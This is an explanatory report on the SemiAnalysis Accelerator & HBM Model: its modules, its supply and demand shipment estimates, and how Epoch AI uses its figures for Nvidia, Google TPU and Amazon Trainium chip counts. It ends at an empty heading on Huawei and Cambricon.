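# The SemiAnalysis Accelerator Industry Model as a source for AI chip supply estimates

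## What is the Accelerator Model, and what does a buyer get?

The Accelerator Model is a commercial dataset with estimates of how many AI chips of each kind ship each quarter, what they sell for, what memory they carry, and who buys them. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), a Google tensor processing unit (TPU) or an Amazon Trainium. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI, compiles the dataset and sells it to companies and investors. The firm first sold it as the Accelerator Industry Model and now calls it the Accelerator & HBM Model.

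People buy these estimates because the companies that know the real numbers publish few of them. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but rarely how many chips it sold. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has made, and sales figures would not reveal the total because Google runs so many of them in its own data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced accelerators, does not disclose how many it can package. So anyone who wants to know how much computing power a company or a country has must estimate it from indirect evidence. Some groups, such as the research group Epoch AI, do this in public. Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents its estimates of how much advanced chipmaking capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The Accelerator Model covers many more companies and breaks its estimates down by product.

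### How manufacturers build an accelerator

Most columns in the dataset correspond to a manufacturing step, and the terms make little sense to a reader who doesn't know the steps. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains the steps using Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that AI companies were rushing to buy at the time.

The logic die does the calculating. TSMC patterns copies of it onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cuts them apart. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area (26 by 33 millimetres) that a lithography machine can expose at once, so a wafer holds only a few dozen. Some of these dies are defective, and the yield is the share that work.

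High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die. Each stack consists of ordinary memory chips piled on a controller die, with wires running vertically through the silicon. In 2023, a stack typically had eight memory layers. A stack transfers data over 1,024 lines at once, compared with 64 for a standard memory module, which matters because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The H100 has room for six stacks. Its main version uses five 16-gigabyte stacks, and a blank piece of silicon fills the sixth place as structural support.

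TSMC joins these parts with a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose fine wiring links them, and then attaches the whole assembly to a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging. Analysts usually quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. The number of accelerators this yields depends on package size, because fewer large packages fit on a wafer. Of the several CoWoS variants, Nvidia used CoWoS-S, which has a solid silicon interposer, for its Hopper chips and moved to CoWoS-L for the Blackwell generation, as Futurum Group noted. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in layers of wiring, which makes larger packages practical.

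Finally, contract manufacturers put the finished packages into servers and racks. An Nvidia HGX server board typically carries eight GPUs, and an NVL72 rack carries 72. To use a shipment figure, a reader therefore needs to know whether a "unit" means a package, a server or a rack.

In 2023, CoWoS packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, limited how many accelerators could ship. According to Patel and colleagues, utilization of TSMC's N5 lines had fallen below 70%, and Nvidia was ordering H100 wafers well ahead of need and storing them nearly finished at TSMC until there was enough capacity to package them. That explains why a dataset about chip shipments covers packaging and memory in such detail. The problem persists. *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), from the rival firm Counterpoint Research, lists capacity constraints and yield risk among the drawbacks of HBM's dependence on CoWoS.

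### The firm behind it

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis and is its chief executive and chief analyst. His profile on the company's site, *Dylan Patel*, describes its growth from a solo venture into a team since 2020. The company is best known for its newsletter but also sells consulting, technical due diligence for investors, and API access to its data. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, a secondary account, puts expected annual revenue above $100 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and attributes most of it to research and data sales to companies and investors.

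The Accelerator Model is one of a family of SemiAnalysis products. The firm's *The AI buildout, quantified* advertises fourteen "institutional models", one of which is a research service, covering subjects from cluster networking and memory prices to data centres, electricity and orbital computing. These products share data. The firm's data-centre model uses accelerator shipments to estimate each operator's power needs, and ChipBook, its monthly industry tracker, includes findings from the Accelerator Model. If the same shipment trend appears in two SemiAnalysis products, both are therefore probably using the same estimate.

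### The five modules

SemiAnalysis' current product page, *Accelerator & HBM Model*, divides the dataset into five modules. The first gives quarterly shipments and average selling prices (ASPs) for each SKU, or specific product version. The H100 and H200 are separate SKUs, as are the reduced versions that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20. A reference sheet lists each chip's memory type, number of HBM stacks, layers per stack, total capacity and bandwidth. The module covers merchant chips, which a company such as Nvidia or AMD sells to anyone, and custom chips, which a company such as Google or Amazon commissions for itself. It also forecasts accelerator revenue for seven suppliers, including Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which earn money by helping others develop custom chips.

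Separate figures for units and prices matter because spending is one multiplied by the other. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of accelerator spending in 2030 by 40%. It cut its forecasts for that year by only 15% for logic silicon area and 12% for the amount of HBM. Most of the spending cut came from lower assumed prices, so someone who inferred chip volumes from the dollar figure alone would have greatly overestimated how far they fell.

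The supply-chain module follows the manufacturing steps described above. For each chip and quarter, it gives the number of foundry wafers by production process, the number of packaging wafers, the package size, the dies per wafer and the yield. It covers packaging at TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. It also counts die-attach steps, in which a machine places a die in a package, because these are relevant to sales of those machines. Finally, it tracks which contract manufacturer assembles racks for which customer. SemiAnalysis uses these capacity orders to work out how many units could be made (the supply view) and compares the result with a separate count of units actually shipped (the demand view).

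The model has a separate module for HBM, which SemiAnalysis calls the binding constraint for most of the accelerators in the dataset. A buyer can see how many stacks go to each SKU, how many wafers SK hynix, Samsung and Micron start for HBM, and reference prices by supplier, customer and memory generation.

Another module covers optical engines, components that turn electrical signals into light so that chips and switches can exchange data over fibre. It counts shipments of TSMC's version, COUPE, and assigns them to particular Nvidia switches and accelerator platforms. This is the least relevant part of the model for someone who only wants to know how many accelerators exist.

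The customer module is probably the most valuable one for research on who controls computing power. It estimates shipments to more than 60 buyers and each buyer's installed base (all the accelerators it has accumulated). The buyers include American and Chinese hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta), "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, ordinary enterprises, startups, and government-backed programmes.

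SemiAnalysis converts each installed base into computing speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and does so in two ways. Peak FLOPS is the theoretical maximum of all the chips together. Effective FLOPS allows for the fact that real workloads never reach the maximum:

effective FLOPS = peak FLOPS × model FLOPs utilization (MFU)

MFU is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses. If a chip has a peak of 1,000 teraFLOPS and training uses 40% of it, the chip contributes 400 teraFLOPS. MFU differs by chip, so two buyers with the same total peak speed can have different effective totals. Outside researchers often prefer to measure in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed as a mixed collection of accelerators.

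### How the scope has grown

SemiAnalysis was selling a model of this kind by July 2023, when Patel and colleagues published a chart of TSMC's CoWoS customers with no scale and added, "we offer our model with actual units." The firm has since rewritten the product page several times. The versions are undated, but the chips each one lists suggest their order.

| Version of the product page | Chip designers named | Period covered | New names |
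|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator Industry Model, shorter list | 9 | 2023–2027 | |
| Accelerator Industry Model, longer list | 11 | 2023–2027 | Tesla, Iluvatar CoreX |
| Accelerator & HBM Model, earlier | 15 | 2023–2027 | OpenAI, SoftBank, Apple, Cambricon |
| Accelerator & HBM Model, current | 22 | 2021–2030 | Cerebras, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, Hygon, Enflame, Moore Threads |

The current version has more than 85 SKUs. The number of buyers has hardly changed, since the shorter version of SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model* already advertised "over 60 major customers". Memory data was also included before the name changed, and the longer version of SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model* listed HBM type, layers, stacks and manufacturer. The first page under the new title, an earlier version of SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, still had the 2023–2027 range. The longer time span,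 the HBM prices and the optical module came later.

Figures from different years may not be directly comparable, because the model's chip lists have changed. The older pages list Google's "Ghostfish" as a version of TPU v6 and "Sunfish" as v7; they are now listed as v7 and v8, respectively. All the earlier lists include Amazon's Inferentia chips, but Trainium is the only Amazon chip on the current one, so an old total for "Amazon chips" may not cover the same products as a recent total.

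The model also combines estimates for past quarters with forecasts out to 2030, and revisions can affect the two very differently. According to 456X Semi-AI, SemiAnalysis's November 2026 update left its 2026 spending estimate nearly unchanged at $392 billion but cut its 2029 forecast by 41%, to $796 billion.

### Who buys it, and what they receive

SemiAnalysis names three groups of customers. Hyperscalers and chip companies use the dataset to see which accelerators their rivals will deploy and how many. Investors use it to forecast revenue for companies along the supply chain. Foundries, packaging firms and other suppliers use it to decide how much capacity to add, since it indicates where HBM is short and how much packaging capacity customers have already booked. Some buyers are therefore companies whose own chips the dataset counts.

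Customers receive an Excel workbook, access to an online dashboard, and update notes and webinars for each release. Earlier product pages specified a year of quarterly updates, but releases can come faster. 456X Semi-AI dated the November revision to the 13th, 11 days after the previous one. SemiAnalysis restricts its models to institutional customers and publishes no price for this one. The sales team quotes a price after discussing what the client needs.

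A newsletter subscription does not include the dataset. The newsletter has more than 284,000 readers a month by SemiAnalysis' count, and Longport gives the price of full access to the newsletter as $500 a year. Its articles include only selected numbers from the firm's own research. In 2023, a reader could learn for free that Nvidia would soon ship more than 400,000 H100s per quarter. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the firm's data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Converting that figure to a number of chips requires knowing which models they were and how much power SemiAnalysis assigns to each.

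News reports of the paid figures are a step further from the source. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) repeated a headline number from the November revision within days, and that number agrees with the growth rates 456X Semi-AI had published. *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, is harder to reconcile with those rates. It described a SemiAnalysis report of 25 November with large cuts starting in 2026, the year 456X Semi-AI had found almost unchanged. SemiAnalysis may have revised its figures again in between, or one of the two accounts may be imprecise. A subscriber with both workbooks could check quickly.

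## How are the shipment figures built?

SemiAnalysis explains in a few sentences how it reconciles the supply view (the units that could be made) with the demand view (the units that shipped). It publishes no equations, so the formula below is a reconstruction. Any estimate that starts from wafers, packaging and memory has to take roughly this form, though SemiAnalysis's workbook probably has more terms.

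### The supply view

SemiAnalysis builds its supply estimates from foundry wafer starts, packaging capacity bookings and HBM build plans, each of which limits output.

The logic ceiling is the number of working dies divided by the number each accelerator needs. An H100 needs one and Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two, so it helps to count in "logic sets", each containing the dies for one accelerator. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer while it is still part of a wafer, which is later cut into separate packages. The packaging ceiling is the number of packages that can be started, calculated as the number of CoWoS wafers times the number of packages that fit on each, which depends on package size. The memory ceiling is the number of HBM stacks divided by the stacks per chip.

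The lowest ceiling determines how many packages can start, and some of those fail:

good units = min(logic sets, CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

In an invented example, a chip designer has plenty of logic dies and has booked 10,000 CoWoS wafers for the quarter. At 16 packages per wafer, it could start 160,000 packages. But each chip needs eight HBM stacks and the designer has only 1,040,000, enough for 130,000 packages. Memory is the bottleneck, and this chip can't use the other 30,000 packaging slots. If 90% of the 130,000 packages work, the designer gets 117,000 good units.

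SemiAnalysis applied this reasoning to Huawei in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce enough logic in 2025 for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but put Huawei's shipments that year at 805,000 because Huawei lacked the HBM for the rest. For 2026, it expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory, so the 2026 forecast depends almost entirely on one estimate of memory output. The range is also a little loose, because each chip uses eight stacks, so 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips and 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million.

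The input that limits shipments can change from year to year. Packaging and HBM limited them in 2023, but Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, identify TSMC's 3 nm logic capacity as the main bottleneck. They expect AI chips to take just under 60% of that capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. HBM can still be the limiting input for most accelerators in the dataset, which includes many older and Chinese chips that do not use TSMC's 3 nm process.

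### The demand view and the gap

SemiAnalysis says it tracks shipments independently of capacity, but doesn't explain how. Its articles mention "channel checks", which usually means asking suppliers and customers what they are building and buying. For a sister product, the Foundry Model, it lists company filings, customs data, primary research and models of how many wafers each machine can process. Its ChipBook also tracks memory exports and an index of Nvidia's server-component suppliers. The accelerator team probably uses some of this material, but SemiAnalysis doesn't publicly connect any of it to a particular shipment figure.

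If 105,000 of the 117,000 hypothetical chips ship, the other 12,000 could be sitting in inventory or waiting for server parts, or they might not exist because the supply estimate was too high. SemiAnalysis says constraints show up first in this gap. That is reasonable, but the size of the gap alone does not show whether the cause is a constraint or a mistake in the estimate.

Some chips count as produced but not as sold because Nvidia still holds them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could no longer sell when the United States restricted their export in April 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. Unfinished chips are harder to find because they may not appear in Nvidia's inventory. Patel and colleagues explained that when Nvidia stockpiled H100 wafers at TSMC in 2023, TSMC kept them on its own books.

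The choice of count also affects estimates of computing speed. If each chip in this invented example has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPS, the 105,000 shipped chips have a combined peak of 1.05 × 10²⁰ FLOPS. At 40% MFU, their effective speed is 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. Using the 117,000 figure instead would inflate both totals by 11%. An error in MFU would change only the effective speed, which would be 3.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS at 30%.

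### How errors pass through

An error in packaging yield always changes the supply view. An error in one of the ceilings may not matter at all, as variations on the same invented example show:

| Assumption changed | Lowest ceiling | Good units | Gap to 105,000 shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Memory, 130,000 | 117,000 | 12,000 |
| Packaging yield 98%, not 90% | Memory, 130,000 | 127,400 | 22,400 |
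| 14 packages per wafer, not 16 | Memory, 130,000 | 117,000 | 12,000 |
| 12 packages per wafer, not 16 | Packaging, 120,000 | 108,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% fewer HBM stacks | Memory, 123,500 | 111,150 | 6,150 |

The 90% yield is low by current standards. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) gives a higher figure, and Epoch AI assumes 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. Raising the yield to 98% adds only 9% to the number of good units but nearly doubles the unexplained gap. Small input errors can therefore create an apparent shortage further down the supply chain.

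Logic yields are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates them at 50–85% for advanced processes. An error in the logic yield doesn't affect the shipment estimate when logic dies are plentiful, as in the example, but it would matter a great deal for a chip whose designer cannot get enough 3 nm wafers.

Product mix can change the unit count even when capacity stays the same. SemiAnalysis calculated that the 2.9 million Ascend dies Huawei obtained from TSMC were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million accelerators in total. The same dies would make 2.9 million accelerators if all were used for 910Bs, or 1.45 million if all were used for 910Cs.

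Wafers shared between Nvidia and Google pose the same problem. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 25% of smartphone makers' 3 nm wafers to AI would yield about 0.7 million Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPU v7s, roughly two TPUs for each Rubin. Their figures for moving 5% are 0.1 million and 0.3 million, a ratio of three to one. The difference is probably due to rounding, which makes the small numbers in an article a poor basis for calculating chips per wafer.

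### Memory suppliers and customers

SemiAnalysis estimates HBM supply separately for each memory maker, because accelerators need particular kinds of memory that not every supplier can make. It estimates each maker's supply of memory dies from its HBM wafer starts and the number of dies that fit on a wafer. The number of layers in a stack then determines how many stacks those dies make. Amazon's Trainium3 uses twelve-layer stacks where its predecessor used eight-layer ones, so the same number of dies makes a third fewer stacks.

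Each supplier's share matters when SemiAnalysis assigns stacks to individual accelerators. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia wants its next memory generation, HBM4, to run at about 11 gigabits per second per pin, and that Micron is behind SK hynix and Samsung in reaching that speed. If 200,000 of the stacks in the invented example came from a supplier that had missed the specification, the memory ceiling would drop to 105,000 and the good units to 94,500, which is fewer than the number shipped. An analyst would have to conclude that the designer had used old stock or that one of the inputs was wrong.

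Customers enter the dataset at two points. The first is when TSMC divides its capacity among chip designers, which affects how many of each chip they can make. These shares change over time. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has been getting more 3 nm capacity. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's use of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. Using last year's shares would therefore give the wrong chip counts for AMD and Nvidia, even if the figure for TSMC's total capacity were right.

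The second division splits the finished accelerators among the companies that buy them. SemiAnalysis' tracking of rack assembly presumably helps with this. Mistakenly crediting 10,000 chips to Microsoft instead of Meta would leave the world total unchanged but distort both companies' installed bases. The error would carry over into later quarters because an installed base is cumulative.

### Public estimates of CoWoS capacity

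Outsiders can't see TSMC's packaging bookings, but they can find estimates of its total capacity. TSMC gives only a growth rate, more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wafer figures come from analysts and the trade press. Nenni, in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, gives figures for 2023 to 2026, with the last two years being forecasts. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays a newer estimate from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports what she calls market chatter.

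| Year | TSMC CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Nenni |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Nenni |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 (forecast) | Nenni |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (older forecast) | Nenni |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen |

The newer estimate has a 30% higher midpoint for 2026. TrendForce's report adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at outside packaging firms, so an analyst also has to decide whose capacity to count. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to deliver, according to Chen, so orders for it give some advance warning of expansions. SemiAnalysis includes equipment requirements in its supply estimates.

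Experts also describe the shortage differently. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing". In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. The investors cited by TrendForce expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, which would fit both descriptions.

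### Epoch AI's model runs in the other direction

Epoch AI starts with estimates of how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold, and works back to the components those chips must have used. Its packaging formula is the SemiAnalysis calculation turned around:

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The logic and memory formulas also divide by packaging yield, because a failed package wastes its logic die and HBM. Epoch AI then compares the components used with the total supply. It estimates logic supply by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. For CoWoS, it interpolates linearly between year-end capacity estimates, including Nenni's. It measures HBM in dollars, using memory makers' revenue and market shares.

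Chips are sold weeks after they are made, so Epoch AI has to estimate when their components were used. It assumes that packaging happens about eight weeks before sale and assigns two-thirds of CoWoS and HBM use to the previous quarter. It counts logic wafers when they are completed, which it assumes is ten weeks before sale, and assigns 77% of them to the previous quarter. If the invented designer sold its 105,000 chips in the second quarter, 70,000 of them would count against packaging capacity in the first. Ignoring the lag while sales are growing would understate current use, because most chips packaged in one quarter are sold in the next, when sales are larger.

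Epoch AI also adds chips that companies have made but not sold, which takes some guesswork. For example, Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of unfinished inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the units had reached packaging, with a range of 55–82%.

The results suggest that the bottleneck moved from CoWoS to HBM during 2025. The four designers' share of CoWoS supply fell from 99% in the first quarter to 84% in the fourth, while their share of HBM supply rose from 64–68% throughout 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025. The rest goes into a category called "Other", which, like SemiAnalysis' gap, includes both real activity and error. "Other" made up 36% of HBM supply in late 2024. Epoch AI attributes much of this to Chinese companies stockpiling memory before export controls took effect, based partly on a SemiAnalysis estimate of Samsung's exports.

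The most useful difference for an outside reader is that Epoch AI publishes its assumptions and their ranges. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its model runs 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to produce 90% intervals, and that annual figures are more reliable than quarterly ones. The intervals can be wide. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI used Broadcom's revenue guidance to estimate 441,000 TPUs, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000.

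Readers can also see when the assumptions change. An earlier version from Epoch AI used a 16-week lag for logic and assumed that half of unfinished inventory had reached packaging. In that version, the four designers' estimated share of 2025 supply was over 90% for CoWoS and about 12% for logic, compared with 87% and 10% now. The documentation isn't entirely consistent, because the FAQ still lists a 12-week lag for logic.

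### What SemiAnalysis leaves out

SemiAnalysis publicly describes the order of the steps and the kinds of data used in each. It does not publish its assumed yields, the sources behind individual figures, how it weights conflicting views, or any error ranges. Subscribers get the packaging yields, but they may not get the weights or error ranges, which the product page doesn't list. If SemiAnalysis published a single number for the invented chip, a reader could not tell whether it was the 105,000 that shipped, the 117,000 that the designer could have made, or a compromise between them.

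## Which public estimates draw on SemiAnalysis, and how heavily?

Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset uses analyst coverage from SemiAnalysis as one of several sources. The dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists the evidence as earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and media reports.

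The effect of an error in a SemiAnalysis figure depends on how Epoch AI uses the figure. If Epoch AI adopts a chip count, any error in the count carries over to its own estimate. If it uses a price to convert revenue into chips, a price that is 10% too low makes the count about 11% too high. Sometimes it uses SemiAnalysis's work only to spread a known total over several quarters, so an error puts chips in the wrong quarter but doesn't change the total. Sometimes it only compares a finished estimate with SemiAnalysis's, so an error affects readers' confidence in the estimate but not the estimate itself.

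| Chips | What sets the total | What SemiAnalysis supplies | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue ÷ price | Some of the price evidence | Price input |
| Google TPU | Broadcom revenue ÷ modelled price | A comment on when production starts | Pattern over time |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's disclosure | The split between periods, and a unit cost | Pattern over time, cost input |
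| Huawei Ascend | Analysts' estimates | Most of the 2025 count | Volume adopted |
| Cambricon | Annual report | Supporting evidence for 2024 | Cross-check |
| AMD | AMD's disclosures ÷ price | Nothing that Epoch AI names | None |

The assumption is largely true only for Huawei, whose chips made up about 5% of the computing power in the dataset for 2025.

Epoch AI doesn't attribute any of these inputs to the paid dataset. In the FAQ for its companion data on chip ownership, it says that it relies on analysts' public research and that its work doesn't replace their proprietary research. But a figure in a public article can still originate in the paid dataset. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* credits the Accelerator Model for its estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic.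 Epoch AI's documentation includes no such credit for the SemiAnalysis figures it cites, so readers can't tell whether these publicly available figures originated in the paid dataset.

Subscribers may also get information sooner. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* says the firm told Accelerator Model clients in early August 2025 that TPU orders for 2026 had risen sharply, and in early September that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October.

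### Nvidia

Nvidia reports its "Compute" revenue, which excludes most networking equipment. The total from February 2022 to October 2025 was about $264 billion. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip generations, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides by an average price per chip.

The last step uses SemiAnalysis's price estimates. In May 2023 the firm estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and in 2024 it listed $24,000 as the average price of both the H100 and the H200. The Financial Times also relied on the firm directly, quoting a lower SemiAnalysis figure of $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024. Epoch AI weighed these figures against other evidence, including analyst estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 reported by CNBC. The best evidence came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that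 Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 generation) outside China, which works out to $25,000 each.

For 2024, Epoch AI chose a range of $25,000 to $32,000, all of it above SemiAnalysis's figure. It raised the range partly because Nvidia's revenue includes some server parts.

Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's rack prices in a similar way. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of Blackwell GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which is lower than SemiAnalysis's range because part of the rack price pays for networking and for components that other companies sell.

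Huang's disclosure provides a way to check the results through October 2025:

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Huang's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |

The 6 million Blackwell figure on Huang's slide counts the two dies in each package separately. Both columns leave out the chips Nvidia designed for China.

SemiAnalysis's prices would have made both estimates worse if Epoch AI had used them unadjusted. Epoch AI needed Nvidia's Compute revenue per GPU, which lies somewhere between the price of a bare GPU and the per-GPU price of a complete rack. Dividing its estimate of about $126 billion in Hopper revenue by SemiAnalysis's bare GPU price of $24,000 would have given 5.25 million GPUs. Dividing Blackwell revenue by the full rack price would have lowered the Blackwell count by about a fifth, to roughly 2 million.

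The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), fixing a coding error in January 2026 pushed the team's Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to almost what it had been. The Blackwell comparison is probably the better test, and Epoch AI's estimate there was 15% too low.

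### Google's TPUs

Google buys most of its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, so Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue. In fiscal 2024, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips, and its managers said that custom accelerators made up roughly 65–70% of that. Subtracting the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion for 2025.

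To turn this into chips, Epoch AI models what each TPU costs to make, adding up the logic die, HBM, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI thinks the margin could be anywhere from 50% to 65%, and that range changes the estimated number of chips by 43%. None of the SemiAnalysis material that Epoch AI cites for TPUs has nearly as much influence on the estimate.

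Epoch AI compares its modelled prices with those of "one semiconductor research firm", which it doesn't name. The two sets of prices agree closely for three older TPUs, but for the v7 the firm estimates $8,000 and Epoch AI estimates $12,000. Two other sources put the v7 at $12,000 and $13,000. Because the firm is unnamed and Epoch AI uses its prices only as a cross-check, the comparison isn't evidence that Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis.

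Epoch AI names SemiAnalysis only in deciding when each TPU generation entered production. It cites SemiAnalysis's observation that Google now announces TPUs as production ramps up, whereas it used to wait until it was deploying the next generation. Most of the production timeline comes from conversations with unnamed experts. The timeline has little effect on the estimated number of chips but a large effect on their total computing power, because newer TPUs are much faster. When Epoch AI revised its timeline and margins in January 2026, its estimates rose by 5% for the number of TPUs and 36% for their combined computing power.

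The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. But dividing up Broadcom's revenue has become harder since 2024, because subtracting one disclosed customer is no longer enough. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for Broadcom's third financial quarter. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, chief executive Hock Tan said on the earnings call that shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all growing.

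### Amazon's Trainium

Epoch AI's first estimate of the supply of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip in 2025, was far too high. The original *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the total at 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. Epoch used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large data-centre campuses built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million chips, and judged that this was around half of the total.

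SemiAnalysis influenced that judgement but didn't supply the number. It had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2, which suggested that the two campuses held a large share. It had also estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of the two campuses opened, was about 15% of what it would be by the end of the year. But as You and colleagues noted, SemiAnalysis doesn't publicly disclose how many Trainium chips exist. Epoch AI's readers therefore couldn't compare 2.5 million with the figure in the Accelerator Model's workbook unless they subscribed to it.

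On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean either delivered or running. Epoch adopted the figure on 23 March, allowing an error of perhaps 10%. It also cut its end-of-2025 estimate for the two campuses to about 1 million chips, but the revised data-centre method still gives a central total of 1.9 million.

The distribution over time hardly changed, because it still depends heavily on a SemiAnalysis chart. The chart shows how Trainium production grew, but not the number of chips. Epoch AI measured the chart's bars and found that Trainium2 production was about four times higher in 2025 than in 2024.

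| Period | Original estimate | Share | Corrected estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 20% | 300,000 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 34% | 450,000 | 32% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | 46% | 650,000 | 46% |
| Total | 2,500,000 | | 1,400,000 | |

Amazon's disclosure therefore confirms the total but not the quarterly figures. Epoch AI notes that the chart covers finished packages, which reach servers some time later.

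The chart matters more for Amazon's older chips. It implies Amazon made about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while figures from the research firm Omdia imply about 1 million. Epoch AI's estimate covers that whole range. Epoch AI also relies on SemiAnalysis for the cost of a Trainium2, about $4,000. Any error in that cost would cause the same percentage error in estimates of what Amazon spent on the chips, but wouldn't affect estimates of how many it made.

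Packaging data would have given a more accurate estimate than data centres did. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to forecast 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2s for that year. Epoch AI originally thought this looked too low, but its corrected figure for 2025 is 1.1 million. This is mildly encouraging for SemiAnalysis, which works from the same kind of evidence, although one good forecast by another firm is only weak evidence that SemiAnalysis's own numbers are accurate.

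### Huawei and Cambricon

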